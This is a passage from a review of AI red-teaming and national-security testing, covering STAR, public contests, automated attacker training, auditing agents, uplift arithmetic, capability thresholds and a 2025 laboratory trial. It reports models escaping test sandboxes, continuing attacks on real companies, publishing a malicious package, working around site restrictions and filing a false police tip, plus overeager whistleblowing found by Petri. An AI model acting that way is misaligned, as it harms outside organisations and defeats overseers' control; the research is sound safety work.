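In January 2024, 225 testers used these instructions to hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Because the parts of the instructions varied independently, the researchers could compare them much as in a randomised experiment. They found no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately, but the model was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. This was a new pattern within a known harm, since the designers had listed stereotypes in advance and chosen which groups to compare. Testers with an open brief would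 have struggled to establish the pattern, because they would probably not have tried each combination often enough.

STAR also changes who judges the results. Two raters from the targeted group assess each conversation about hate speech or stereotypes, and medical professionals and fact-checkers assess conversations in their own fields. Each rater scores the conversation on a four-point scale and explains the score in writing. If the scores are two or more points apart, a third rater reads both explanations and gives a separate rating. The researchers keep all three ratings because a majority vote could hide the view of the people most affected.

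To test the effect of matching raters to the targeted group, the researchers also collected ratings from people outside it. Raters from inside the group thought the model had broken the rule in 45 per cent of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30 per cent in the paper's text but 39 per cent in its table, and the table's separate figures for the two rules (41 per cent each) are much closer to 39. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where insiders saw a violation in 50 per cent of cases and outsiders in 41 per cent. For stereotypes, the gap of 44 to 41 per cent could be due to chance. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Matching the attackers to the targeted group made no significant difference to their success.

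Raters still disagreed fairly often. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.50 across all the ratings. Some disagreements arose because the instructions didn't make clear whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule. Others arose because some raters blamed the tester when it took a long effort to get the model to break the rule.

Did the extra structure narrow the search? Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's crowdworkers and DEF CON, plus conversations that real users of a proprietary system had flagged as bad. They used software to sort all of these by meaning into 20 groups. The table gives the share of each collection in five of these groups, calculated from their counts.

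| Subject of the conversation | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON 2023 | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

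Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions did not give broader coverage than STAR's detailed ones, but their counts support a slightly weaker claim. The three largest groups contain 56 per cent of STAR's conversations, 52 per cent of Anthropic's and 43 per cent of DEF CON's, so STAR's were the most concentrated by a small margin. STAR's advantage was that its designers had chosen the subjects its conversations concentrated on, whereas nobody had planned for Anthropic's workers to concentrate on asking for help with malicious acts.

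The final column shows a weakness in all three exercises. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1 per cent of the red-teaming conversations. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since STAR's testers could not upload documents as real users can, and the sorting may have picked up writing style as well as subject. Even so, the thousands of testers seem to have spent little time on the situations where ordinary users ran into trouble.

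### Public exercises after DEF CON

One response is to recruit testers who are more like the public. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that public bodies run large exercises with outside organisations and the companies that build AI applications. They argue that company teams are often too uniform and rely on the company's own categories of harm. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that also helped run the DEF CON contest, tried the idea in three pilots in late 2024.

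For NIST's ARIA pilot, it enrolled 457 people online, and any adult living in the United States could join. Besides the meal-planning and television applications, they attacked a travel adviser, trying to make it state false facts or plan nonsensical trips. The 30 highest scorers then went to CAMLIS, a security conference, where they formed two teams and attacked office software from four suppliers. They looked for six categories of risk from a NIST list and also had to assess whether the list was useful for guiding red-teaming. The last pilot, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

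All three pilots gave testers their categories in advance, so none was a fully open search. The CAMLIS organisers at least asked testers to criticise the categories, which is an easy way to learn what a list leaves out. Kennedy and colleagues describe the designs in much more detail than the findings. They argue plausibly that a broad public finds harms that a company team would miss, but they don't compare the two groups in the paper.

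Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, had an even narrower goal. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 specialists from 14 countries spent three hours trying to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, in English and in a language of their own region. Techniques that exploit how a model splits text into tokens succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts in English and 53 per cent in the regional languages. Techniques that rely on social and cultural conventions succeeded more often in English (38 per cent) than in the regional languages (26 per cent). Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within half an hour, but their approach worked less well on applications in other regional languages.

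These figures are somewhat uncertain because testers attempted the same challenges in both languages and could carry over what they had learned. Still, the figures are decent evidence that a safeguard tested only in English may fail in other languages, and in ways that differ between them. All of the successes were new ways to cause data leakage, one of the listed harms.

A larger search is not necessarily more open-ended. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a month-long public challenge with UK AISI on AI agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded. Every attack targeted one of 44 behaviours that the organisers had specified.

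For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and attended three public events. One security specialist told them that much AI red-teaming just looks for ordinary faults that a company should have caught before release, whereas "red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered". Singh and colleagues, like Majumdar and colleagues, object to testing only finished products. At a public event, a tester can report a bad answer but has little opportunity to question the product's purpose, which may be what an affected community mainly objects to.

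### How automated search works

People are slow and expensive, so researchers also use one language model to attack another. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. A proposer model writes a request.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores the answer for harm.
4. A training algorithm rewards the proposer according to the score, which makes it more likely to write similar requests in future.

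*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) established this approach at DeepMind. The simplest version skips the last step. It generates many requests and keeps the ones that work. Perez and colleagues also ran the full loop, training the proposer by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's language. According to Ganguli and colleagues' summary of the results, the method found groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively, and cases where it gave out personal information or leaked private training data. The researchers already knew about these kinds of harm, but for offensive remarks, the program could identify groups that nobody had told it to ask about.

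A basic weakness of the loop is that the proposer can get stuck on one attack. If a request reliably gets a high score, the proposer can most easily earn more reward by repeating it with small changes. Each success makes that request more likely, until the proposer rarely tries anything else. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper and colleagues found that a proposer trained without any reward for variety collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts. The success rate may hide this failure, since a thousand versions of one working attack would still produce a high rate. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore tracks the spread of attacks alongside their success rate.

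One remedy is to add a term for novelty to the reward:

R(x) = H(x) + λN(x).

H(x) is the judge's harm score for the target's answer to request x, N(x) measures how much x differs from earlier requests, and λ is a weight the researchers choose. To calculate N(x), a program typically converts each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures the distance between the list for x and the lists for earlier requests.

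Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and the proposer has found a request that scores 0.9 for harm. Repeating it adds no novelty, so the reward stays at 0.9. If the novelty weight λ is 0.5, a new request that scores only 0.6 for harm but 0.8 for novelty gets a higher reward, 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. The weight is hard to set because the search repeats similar attacks if λ is too low and fills up with irrelevant requests if it is too high. If λ is 1, for example, a harmless but completely new request also gets 1.0, more than the proposer gets for repeating the attack that works.

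*Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan and colleagues (2024), keeps an archive instead. The archive is a grid that might have a row for each type of harm and a column for each style of attack. Each cell holds the best request found so far for that combination. The program picks a request from the archive, has a language model rewrite it to suit another cell, and tries it on the target. If a judge rates the resulting behaviour as worse than what that cell's existing request produced, the new request replaces it. A very successful attack can fill only its own cell, so it can't displace the others. Researchers call this a quality-diversity search.

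The grid also shows gaps in the search, because each empty cell is a combination the search has not yet produced. But the grid cannot reveal a type of harm that has no row, because the people who designed it chose the harms in advance. The program looks only for new routes to every harm on that list.

Novelty rewards have a similar but less obvious limit. They can push the proposer towards requests unlike any before, but the judge still has to recognise the answers as harmful. If the judge can detect only offensive language, it will give a low score to a polite answer containing dangerous financial advice, and the proposer will learn to avoid requests that produce such answers. How much requests differ is also a poor guide to how much the resulting harms differ. Requests about unrelated subjects may produce the same insult, and almost identical requests may lead to quite different failures.

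In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI use a model to generate a large and varied list of goals for attacks, each with its own criteria for success. One example goal, getting an AI to include a recommendation of daily exercise in its answer, is harmless. They then train a proposer to achieve these goals, with extra reward for attacks that differ from its past attempts. Because each goal has its own criteria, the proposer can't earn a reward for one goal by repeating an attack that achieves another. The list may include harms that no one on the team had thought of, but it still depends on what the model that generated it has learned to treat as a harm.

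### A general-purpose attacker

By 2026 researchers were trying to train a proposer that could pursue any goal described to it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) object that most automated methods rely on content filters as judges. A proposer trained against such a filter may produce only attacks that elicit profanity, even if the filter can recognise many other problems. These filters have also had little exposure to the misuse of code and software tools.

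Their method begins with a goal in ordinary language. A large model writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging whether an answer achieves it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then writes the attacks. It loses 0.2 points for an unusable output, gets 0 for a well-formed attack that fails, and gains 1 for a success. The researchers trained it on 36,220 prompts built from one set of goals and tested it on 29,400 prompts built from another. They took the goals from Garak, NVIDIA's testing tool, and held back some that content filters rarely cover. They judged attacks on the held-back goals with Garak's own detectors, which they had not used in training.

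The best model succeeded 85 per cent of the time on goals from the training set, up from 34 per cent before training. On the held-back goals, its success rate rose from 21 to 29 per cent. Another version, trained by attacking Qwen3-8B itself, reached 38 per cent. Some of the skill carried over to the held-back goals, but the improvement was much smaller than on the training goals. Success on some held-back goals peaked early in training and then declined, probably because the model was becoming too specialised in the training goals.

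A few held-back goals had a success rate of zero because the large model had changed the goal too much when it wrote its examples. The attacks were therefore aimed at something other than what the detector checked for. Someone who saw the zero without reading the transcripts could easily have concluded that the target was safe.

Variety remained a problem, as successful attacks by the best trained models were slightly less diverse on average than those by the untrained model. A novelty reward improved both diversity and success on held-back goals in some runs, but it made training unstable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. In early experiments with a single goal and a direct reward from that goal's detector, the proposer learned to satisfy the detector with simpler attacks. Using many goals with different rubrics seems to have prevented most of this.

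The held-back goals were new to the proposer, but people had already written them down in Garak. This is useful for a red team that has just thought of a new harm and wants to test for it quickly without first building a specialised judge, but it doesn't help the team think of the harm. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest studying whether such a model can help human testers explore a wider range of behaviour, which seems a sensible division of labour.

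### Agents that audit other models

Auditing agents come closer to looking for behaviour that nobody has listed. Anthropic released one, an open-source tool called Petri, in October 2025. A researcher gives it a starting instruction in ordinary language, such as to explore what a target model does when it discovers wrongdoing at work. The agent invents the details, plays the users, and makes up results when the target tries to use a tool. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript on dimensions such as deception, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

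In its first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report a fictional employer even when its supposed misconduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers had set out to study whistleblowing, but testers would not normally look for reports of harmless conduct. Finding this fault required a long simulation, because a single question and answer gives a model little chance to act on its own initiative.

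Researchers usually can't say what share of a model's unlisted behaviours a search has found, because nobody knows the total. To measure this, Anthropic planted ten unusual behaviours in test models in July 2025. An auditing agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, without knowing what the researchers had planted, and found seven of the ten. This is encouraging, although planted behaviours may be easier to spot than ones that arise by accident in training.

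A January 2026 version of Petri added more starting instructions and changes meant to make its scenarios more realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025. A researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs, so researchers can use it to turn a discovery into a repeatable test.

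Petri still relies on lists, both in its starting instructions and in the dimensions on which the judge scores transcripts. If a model does something strange that fits none of those dimensions, the transcript will probably get an unremarkable score, and researchers who read only the worst cases may never see it.

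## How is a national-security assessment carried out?

In a national-security assessment, testers try to determine how much a particular AI model would add to an already identified hazard. They study that hazard in depth instead of searching broadly for others. They have to understand the steps an attacker must take to cause harm well enough to tell which ones stop most attackers, and then find out whether the model makes those steps easier.

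### Anthropic's 2023 biology project

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early example. Over six months, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether the company's model could supply harmful biological information, including help with designing or acquiring weapons.

The experts began with threat models. They worked out what kinds of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine them, and how accurate and frequent the model's good answers would need to be. One harmful-sounding answer is rarely enough, because an attacker often has to combine many accurate pieces of information. In Anthropic's earlier crowdworker study, a single bad reply could make an attack count as successful, but in this kind of assessment one might not help an attacker if the model fails on the next question.

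The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protect the public service. They also had to learn how to prompt and jailbreak the model. Anthropic estimates that such a project needs more than 100 hours of work by specialists in the subject and specialists in language models.

The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. This was infrequent in most areas but frequent in some, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with internet access alone, and could enable them to do some tasks they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small at the time, but that the risk could become real within two or three years.

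The project had most of the parts of a modern assessment but lacked a measured baseline. Its comparison with the internet was a judgement, and the company listed a measured comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

### Finding the bottleneck

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends writing detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. Assessors can then look for the stages where AI help would be necessary or very advantageous. At their most general, the stages might be planning, acquisition, production and use.

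For each stage, the experts ask what stops people now. The obstacle may be missing information, which a language model could supply, or it may be a lack of equipment, money or manual skill, or the risk of getting caught. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) notes that physical constraints and practical difficulties remain significant barriers even as models get better at intellectual work.

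How much a model helps an attacker depends heavily on who the attacker is. A novice may fail at a stage that any trained scientist would find routine, while a well-funded team may have plenty of trained scientists but lack one rare kind of specialist. The same model could help the novice enormously and the team hardly at all, or the reverse. The question "is this model dangerous in biology?" is therefore too vague to test until assessors specify whom the model would be helping.

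### The arithmetic of uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. If an attacker has to complete every one of *n* stages, the chance of overall success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where p₁ is the chance of completing the first stage and each later *p* is the chance of completing that stage after completing all the earlier ones. Uplift is the difference between two such chances:

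U = P(with the AI) − P(baseline).

If a route has five independent stages and an attacker without the AI has a 0.6 chance of success at each, the overall chance of success is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If the AI raises the chance at every stage to 0.8, the overall chance becomes 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A fairly modest improvement at each stage therefore makes overall success about four times as likely.

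Now suppose one stage stays at 0.05 whatever the AI does, perhaps because it takes a manual skill that text cannot teach. The attacker's initial chance of success is 0.05 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.6 per cent. Raising the other four stages to 0.8 increases this to only about 2 per cent. The uplift is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 25 in the previous case, although the chance of success still roughly triples. Reporting only the ratios would make the two cases look similar.

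Help with the bottleneck would matter much more. If the AI raised that stage from 0.05 to 0.2 and left the others at 0.6, overall success would be about 2.6 per cent, slightly higher than if it had improved all four other stages instead. This is why experts work so hard to find the bottleneck before anybody tests the model.

Bottlenecks also increase the number of participants a trial needs. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, an organiser needs about 40 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 8 to 33 per cent, but more than 1,000 in each to detect a rise from 0.6 to 2 per cent. A small trial would probably miss the second effect if it measured only complete success, so it makes sense to score each stage as well.

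Assuming that the stages are independent can cause errors in either direction. For example, people differ in skill, so multiplying group averages can badly understate the danger from the most able attackers. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.9 chance of success at every stage and the other half have 0.3. The average is still 0.6 per stage, but overall success is about 30 per cent instead of 8, because the skilled half usually complete every stage.

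An error at the second stage may also go unnoticed until it ruins the fourth. For convenience, a trial may give every participant a correct starting point for each stage, but multiplying the success rates will then overstate the chance of completing every stage. The AI might reduce this problem by catching the early error, or worsen it by repeating the same misconception at every stage.

The simple version of the model also allows only one attempt. If failures use few resources and go unnoticed, repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds, just as they raise an attack success rate. An attacker might also buy what the difficult stage was supposed to produce, or find a way around it. Safeguards make the stages dependent in a different way, because a suspicious request at the first stage may get the account closed and end the AI's help with all the others.

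Finally, small errors in the estimates compound. If the true chance of success with the AI is 0.7 at each stage instead of 0.8, the overall chance of success is 17 per cent, about half the original figure. The calculation helps show which stage matters, but I would not put much trust in the single percentage it produces.

### Ability and safeguards

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assesses a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards in separate stages. An "inherent risk assessment" estimates what the model could contribute without mitigations, and a "residual risk assessment" estimates the risk that remains with them in place.

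The ability test comes first because its result determines how much depends on the safeguards. A jailbreak poses little weapons risk if the model could not help with a weapon even when it complied fully. If the model could help a great deal, the safety of the release depends on refusals, filters and account monitoring, all of which a new jailbreak might defeat months later.

For the ability test, Google tries to approximate the systems that other people will eventually build with the model by giving it extra computing power while it works and suitable scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and use tools. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into building such systems than its assessors can, so the tests need to be conservative.

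In its 2023 project, Anthropic found that filters could make it harder to obtain the whole series of expert answers an attacker would need. When safeguards are tested, a filter that misses some requests may therefore still prevent an attacker from completing the series.

When Google estimates residual risk, it also considers what is available elsewhere. If another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the weakest safeguards on the market become the standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly addresses this by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rival models make the risk it adds look small.

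### A ladder of tests

No single test covers every step from a model's knowledge to real harm, so assessors use several kinds. The tests that more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do are slower and more expensive.

| Test | Procedure | What a poor result suggests | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model answers questions about the relevant science or about practical problems | It lacks information that an attacker would need | Whether a novice would know what to ask or could use the answers |
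| Agent tasks | The model works through several steps with software tools in a simulated setting | It cannot complete the steps with those tools | Whether it would succeed against real, defended targets |
| Expert probing | Specialists pursue realistic scenarios and look for critical mistakes | Its advice would fail somewhere along the route | Whether a less skilled person could get the same help |
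| Uplift trial | People attempt a safe version of the task, some with the AI and some without it | It adds little for people like these in the time allowed | Whether success in the trial would carry over to the real task |

Anthropic had used all four by March 2025. To measure knowledge, it used a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology and compared the model's scores with those of human specialists. To measure cyberattack skills, it used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic wrote some new exercises because the solutions to public ones could have been in a model's training data.

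The company and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then tested models on larger simulated networks of about 50 computers. The models could not get through these networks unaided, but they could carry out a multi-stage attack when the researchers gave them software tools built for the task. Testing the models only without these tools would have suggested that they could not carry out such an attack, so the choice of tools deserves as much attention as the score.

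The uplift studies were small. Anthropic employees and outside participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a Claude model. Some of the outside participants had a helpful-only version, while some employees had a finished product whose refusals may have hindered them. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

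A written plan also doesn't show that someone could complete the task. Trials of practical laboratory work give more direct evidence, but they take much longer, and developers may have released a better model before the results come in. One solution is to run the quicker tests often and save the slower ones for when they could change a decision. Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks whether ability has risen materially, sometimes with lighter forms of the same tests, and then decides whether to repeat the full assessment.

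### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

Cheap tests are mainly good for ruling a risk out. If an attacker needs specific knowledge that the model lacks, the model cannot help with the step that requires it. This reasoning holds only if the knowledge is necessary, the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, and the model is not deliberately underperforming, a problem that a later section discusses.

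Ruling a risk in takes much stronger evidence than ruling it out. A model may answer every question correctly and still leave a novice stuck at the first practical difficulty. To show that the model is dangerous, assessors need evidence that it helps a novice through all the stages, or at least that it removes the bottleneck. As models improve, they score well on the cheap tests, so those tests can no longer rule the risk out. The expensive tests that could rule it in may not be ready by then.

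Anthropic was already in this position by March 2025. Its latest model scored well above the specialists on the virology test, so the company relied on mistakes in the models' plans and experts' mixed opinions to conclude that the risk was still below its threshold. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, although it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold.

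Small trials with people can't rule out a risk with much confidence either. If none of 30 participants completes the task, the true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That rate might be unacceptable for a task that would cause mass casualties.

OpenAI has moved towards taking precautions when it is unsure how capable a model is. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level for cyberattack ability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level for Astra, an unreleased model. It based this judgment on expert assessments and on preliminary tests from the previous few days. OpenAI stepped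 up testing of its safeguards and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

"Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is inconclusive, and a better test might later show that the model was well below the threshold. Tightening safeguards early seems right when a mistake could be catastrophic and further tests would take months, but it may obstruct legitimate researchers. Developers may also eventually attach the phrase to every new model, and it would then no longer help distinguish very dangerous models from moderately dangerous ones.

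### Capability thresholds in 2026

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government requires stronger protection. The table paraphrases the CBRN-weapon and cyberattack thresholds that three leading developers published or applied in 2026.

| Developer | Hazard | The model reaches the threshold if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
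| Anthropic, July 2026 | New chemical or biological weapons | can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN, "tracked" level | gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
| Google, April 2026 | CBRN, "critical" level | gives the same attackers uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale |
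| Google, April 2026 | Cyberattack, "critical" level | gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Cyberattack, "Critical" level | can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold cannot be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, High for biological risk. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company regularly tests for cyberattack skills and uses the results to design safeguards.

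The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve. If assessors instead compared each model with the one before it, four successive models could each add about six percentage points and take an attacker from 8 to 33 per cent without any single increase looking alarming.

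Someone has to decide what "significantly" and "severe" mean in practice, because none of these thresholds is a test score. Google's notion of expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. Two assessors with identical test results could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold.

Google tries to narrow the gap with "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and expert opinion. They sit below the critical level, with a margin meant to keep a model from passing that level unnoticed between full assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the study finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but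 an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google moved it for that reason or just because a model had reached it.

Anthropic has moved further away from fixed tests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that the company's original policy tied each capability level to a set of protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not implement them in time. The version that took effect in February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

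According to the policy, Anthropic also cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy instead calls for developers to make a strong argument for safety, and states that they may disagree about what makes an argument good. This is probably an honest account of the science, but it makes the policy harder to enforce, because an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic kept a promise to pause but will find it much harder to prove that an argument was too weak.

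### When the test itself is dangerous

Experts need to know the correct answers to score a model's answers. The scoring key, a list of the bottlenecks and the model's best answers could together be quite useful to an attacker. Anthropic therefore kept the details of its 2023 findings private, briefed governments and other AI developers, and began piloting a process for reporting such risks confidentially. Some nuclear knowledge is classified, so only a government can run certain tests.

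Secrecy makes the conclusions hard to check. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge every redaction in its public risk reports and to try to give a brief reason for each. It requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models capable of automating AI research and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times.

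Cyber tests can also do damage directly. Assessors give a model tools, tell it to break into something, and switch off the usual misuse filters to measure its underlying ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth, from January. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation with no internet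 access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

The models behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model stopped when it concluded its target was real, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued the attack.

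Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew much of that defence in a later assessment, which concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

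These targeted tests measured whether a model could complete a defined hacking task, but they also produced evidence of a different hazard, one the company had not anticipated in its pre-release checks. No one noticed the January run until August. Targeted tests of agents generate very long records, and it seems wasteful to use them only to check whether the model completed the task. An open-ended reading of the same records might have uncovered the problem months earlier.

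Anthropic has since added a program that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But better isolation would not have prevented every incident. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a separate case that UK AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after its testers had deliberately given it access.

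The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was working on an assignment to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic disclosed the case along with others involving government websites, and attributed most of them to Claude working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports that the company considered them less severe than some earlier incidents, with "minimal real-world impact".

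Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported. This makes the tests safer but less realistic. An attacker's model could look things up and download tools, so a model tested without internet access may score lower than it would in the attacker's hands. Assessors who use that score to rule out a risk will need to leave a wider margin for error.

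## What have tests for national-security hazards found?

AI models have become much better at tasks that matter for weapons and cyberattacks, and in 2026 government testers got past the safeguards on four of the most widely used chatbots. It is less clear how much this helps a real attacker, because few studies compare people with and without access to AI. In the largest public trial to make that comparison in a working laboratory, held in 2025, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work.

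### Novices in a laboratory

Early uplift studies, including ones RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, mostly tested what people could write or look up. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that the few studies of practical laboratory work had been short or had included at most ten people. This left a large gap in the evidence, because someone who can write a convincing plan may still be unable to keep cells alive.

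Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so they were probably better prepared than a random novice from the public.

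The researchers chose five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure out small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a laboratory virus and measure RNA. The organisers told them only the goal of each task and gave them no training except in safety. They had to find a method themselves, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

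An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The organisers blocked the internet-only group from using email, messaging apps and every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to a group, so the two groups should have been similarly skilled at using them. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

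The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so the trial measured something closer to the models' ability than to the protection on the public products. It was not quite equivalent to testing a helpful-only model, because refusal training changes the model itself and some refusals may have remained.

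The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

AI users did somewhat better on the individual tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. Leaving out dropouts can make a comparison misleading, but this one seems fairly credible because the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13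 and 12). The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

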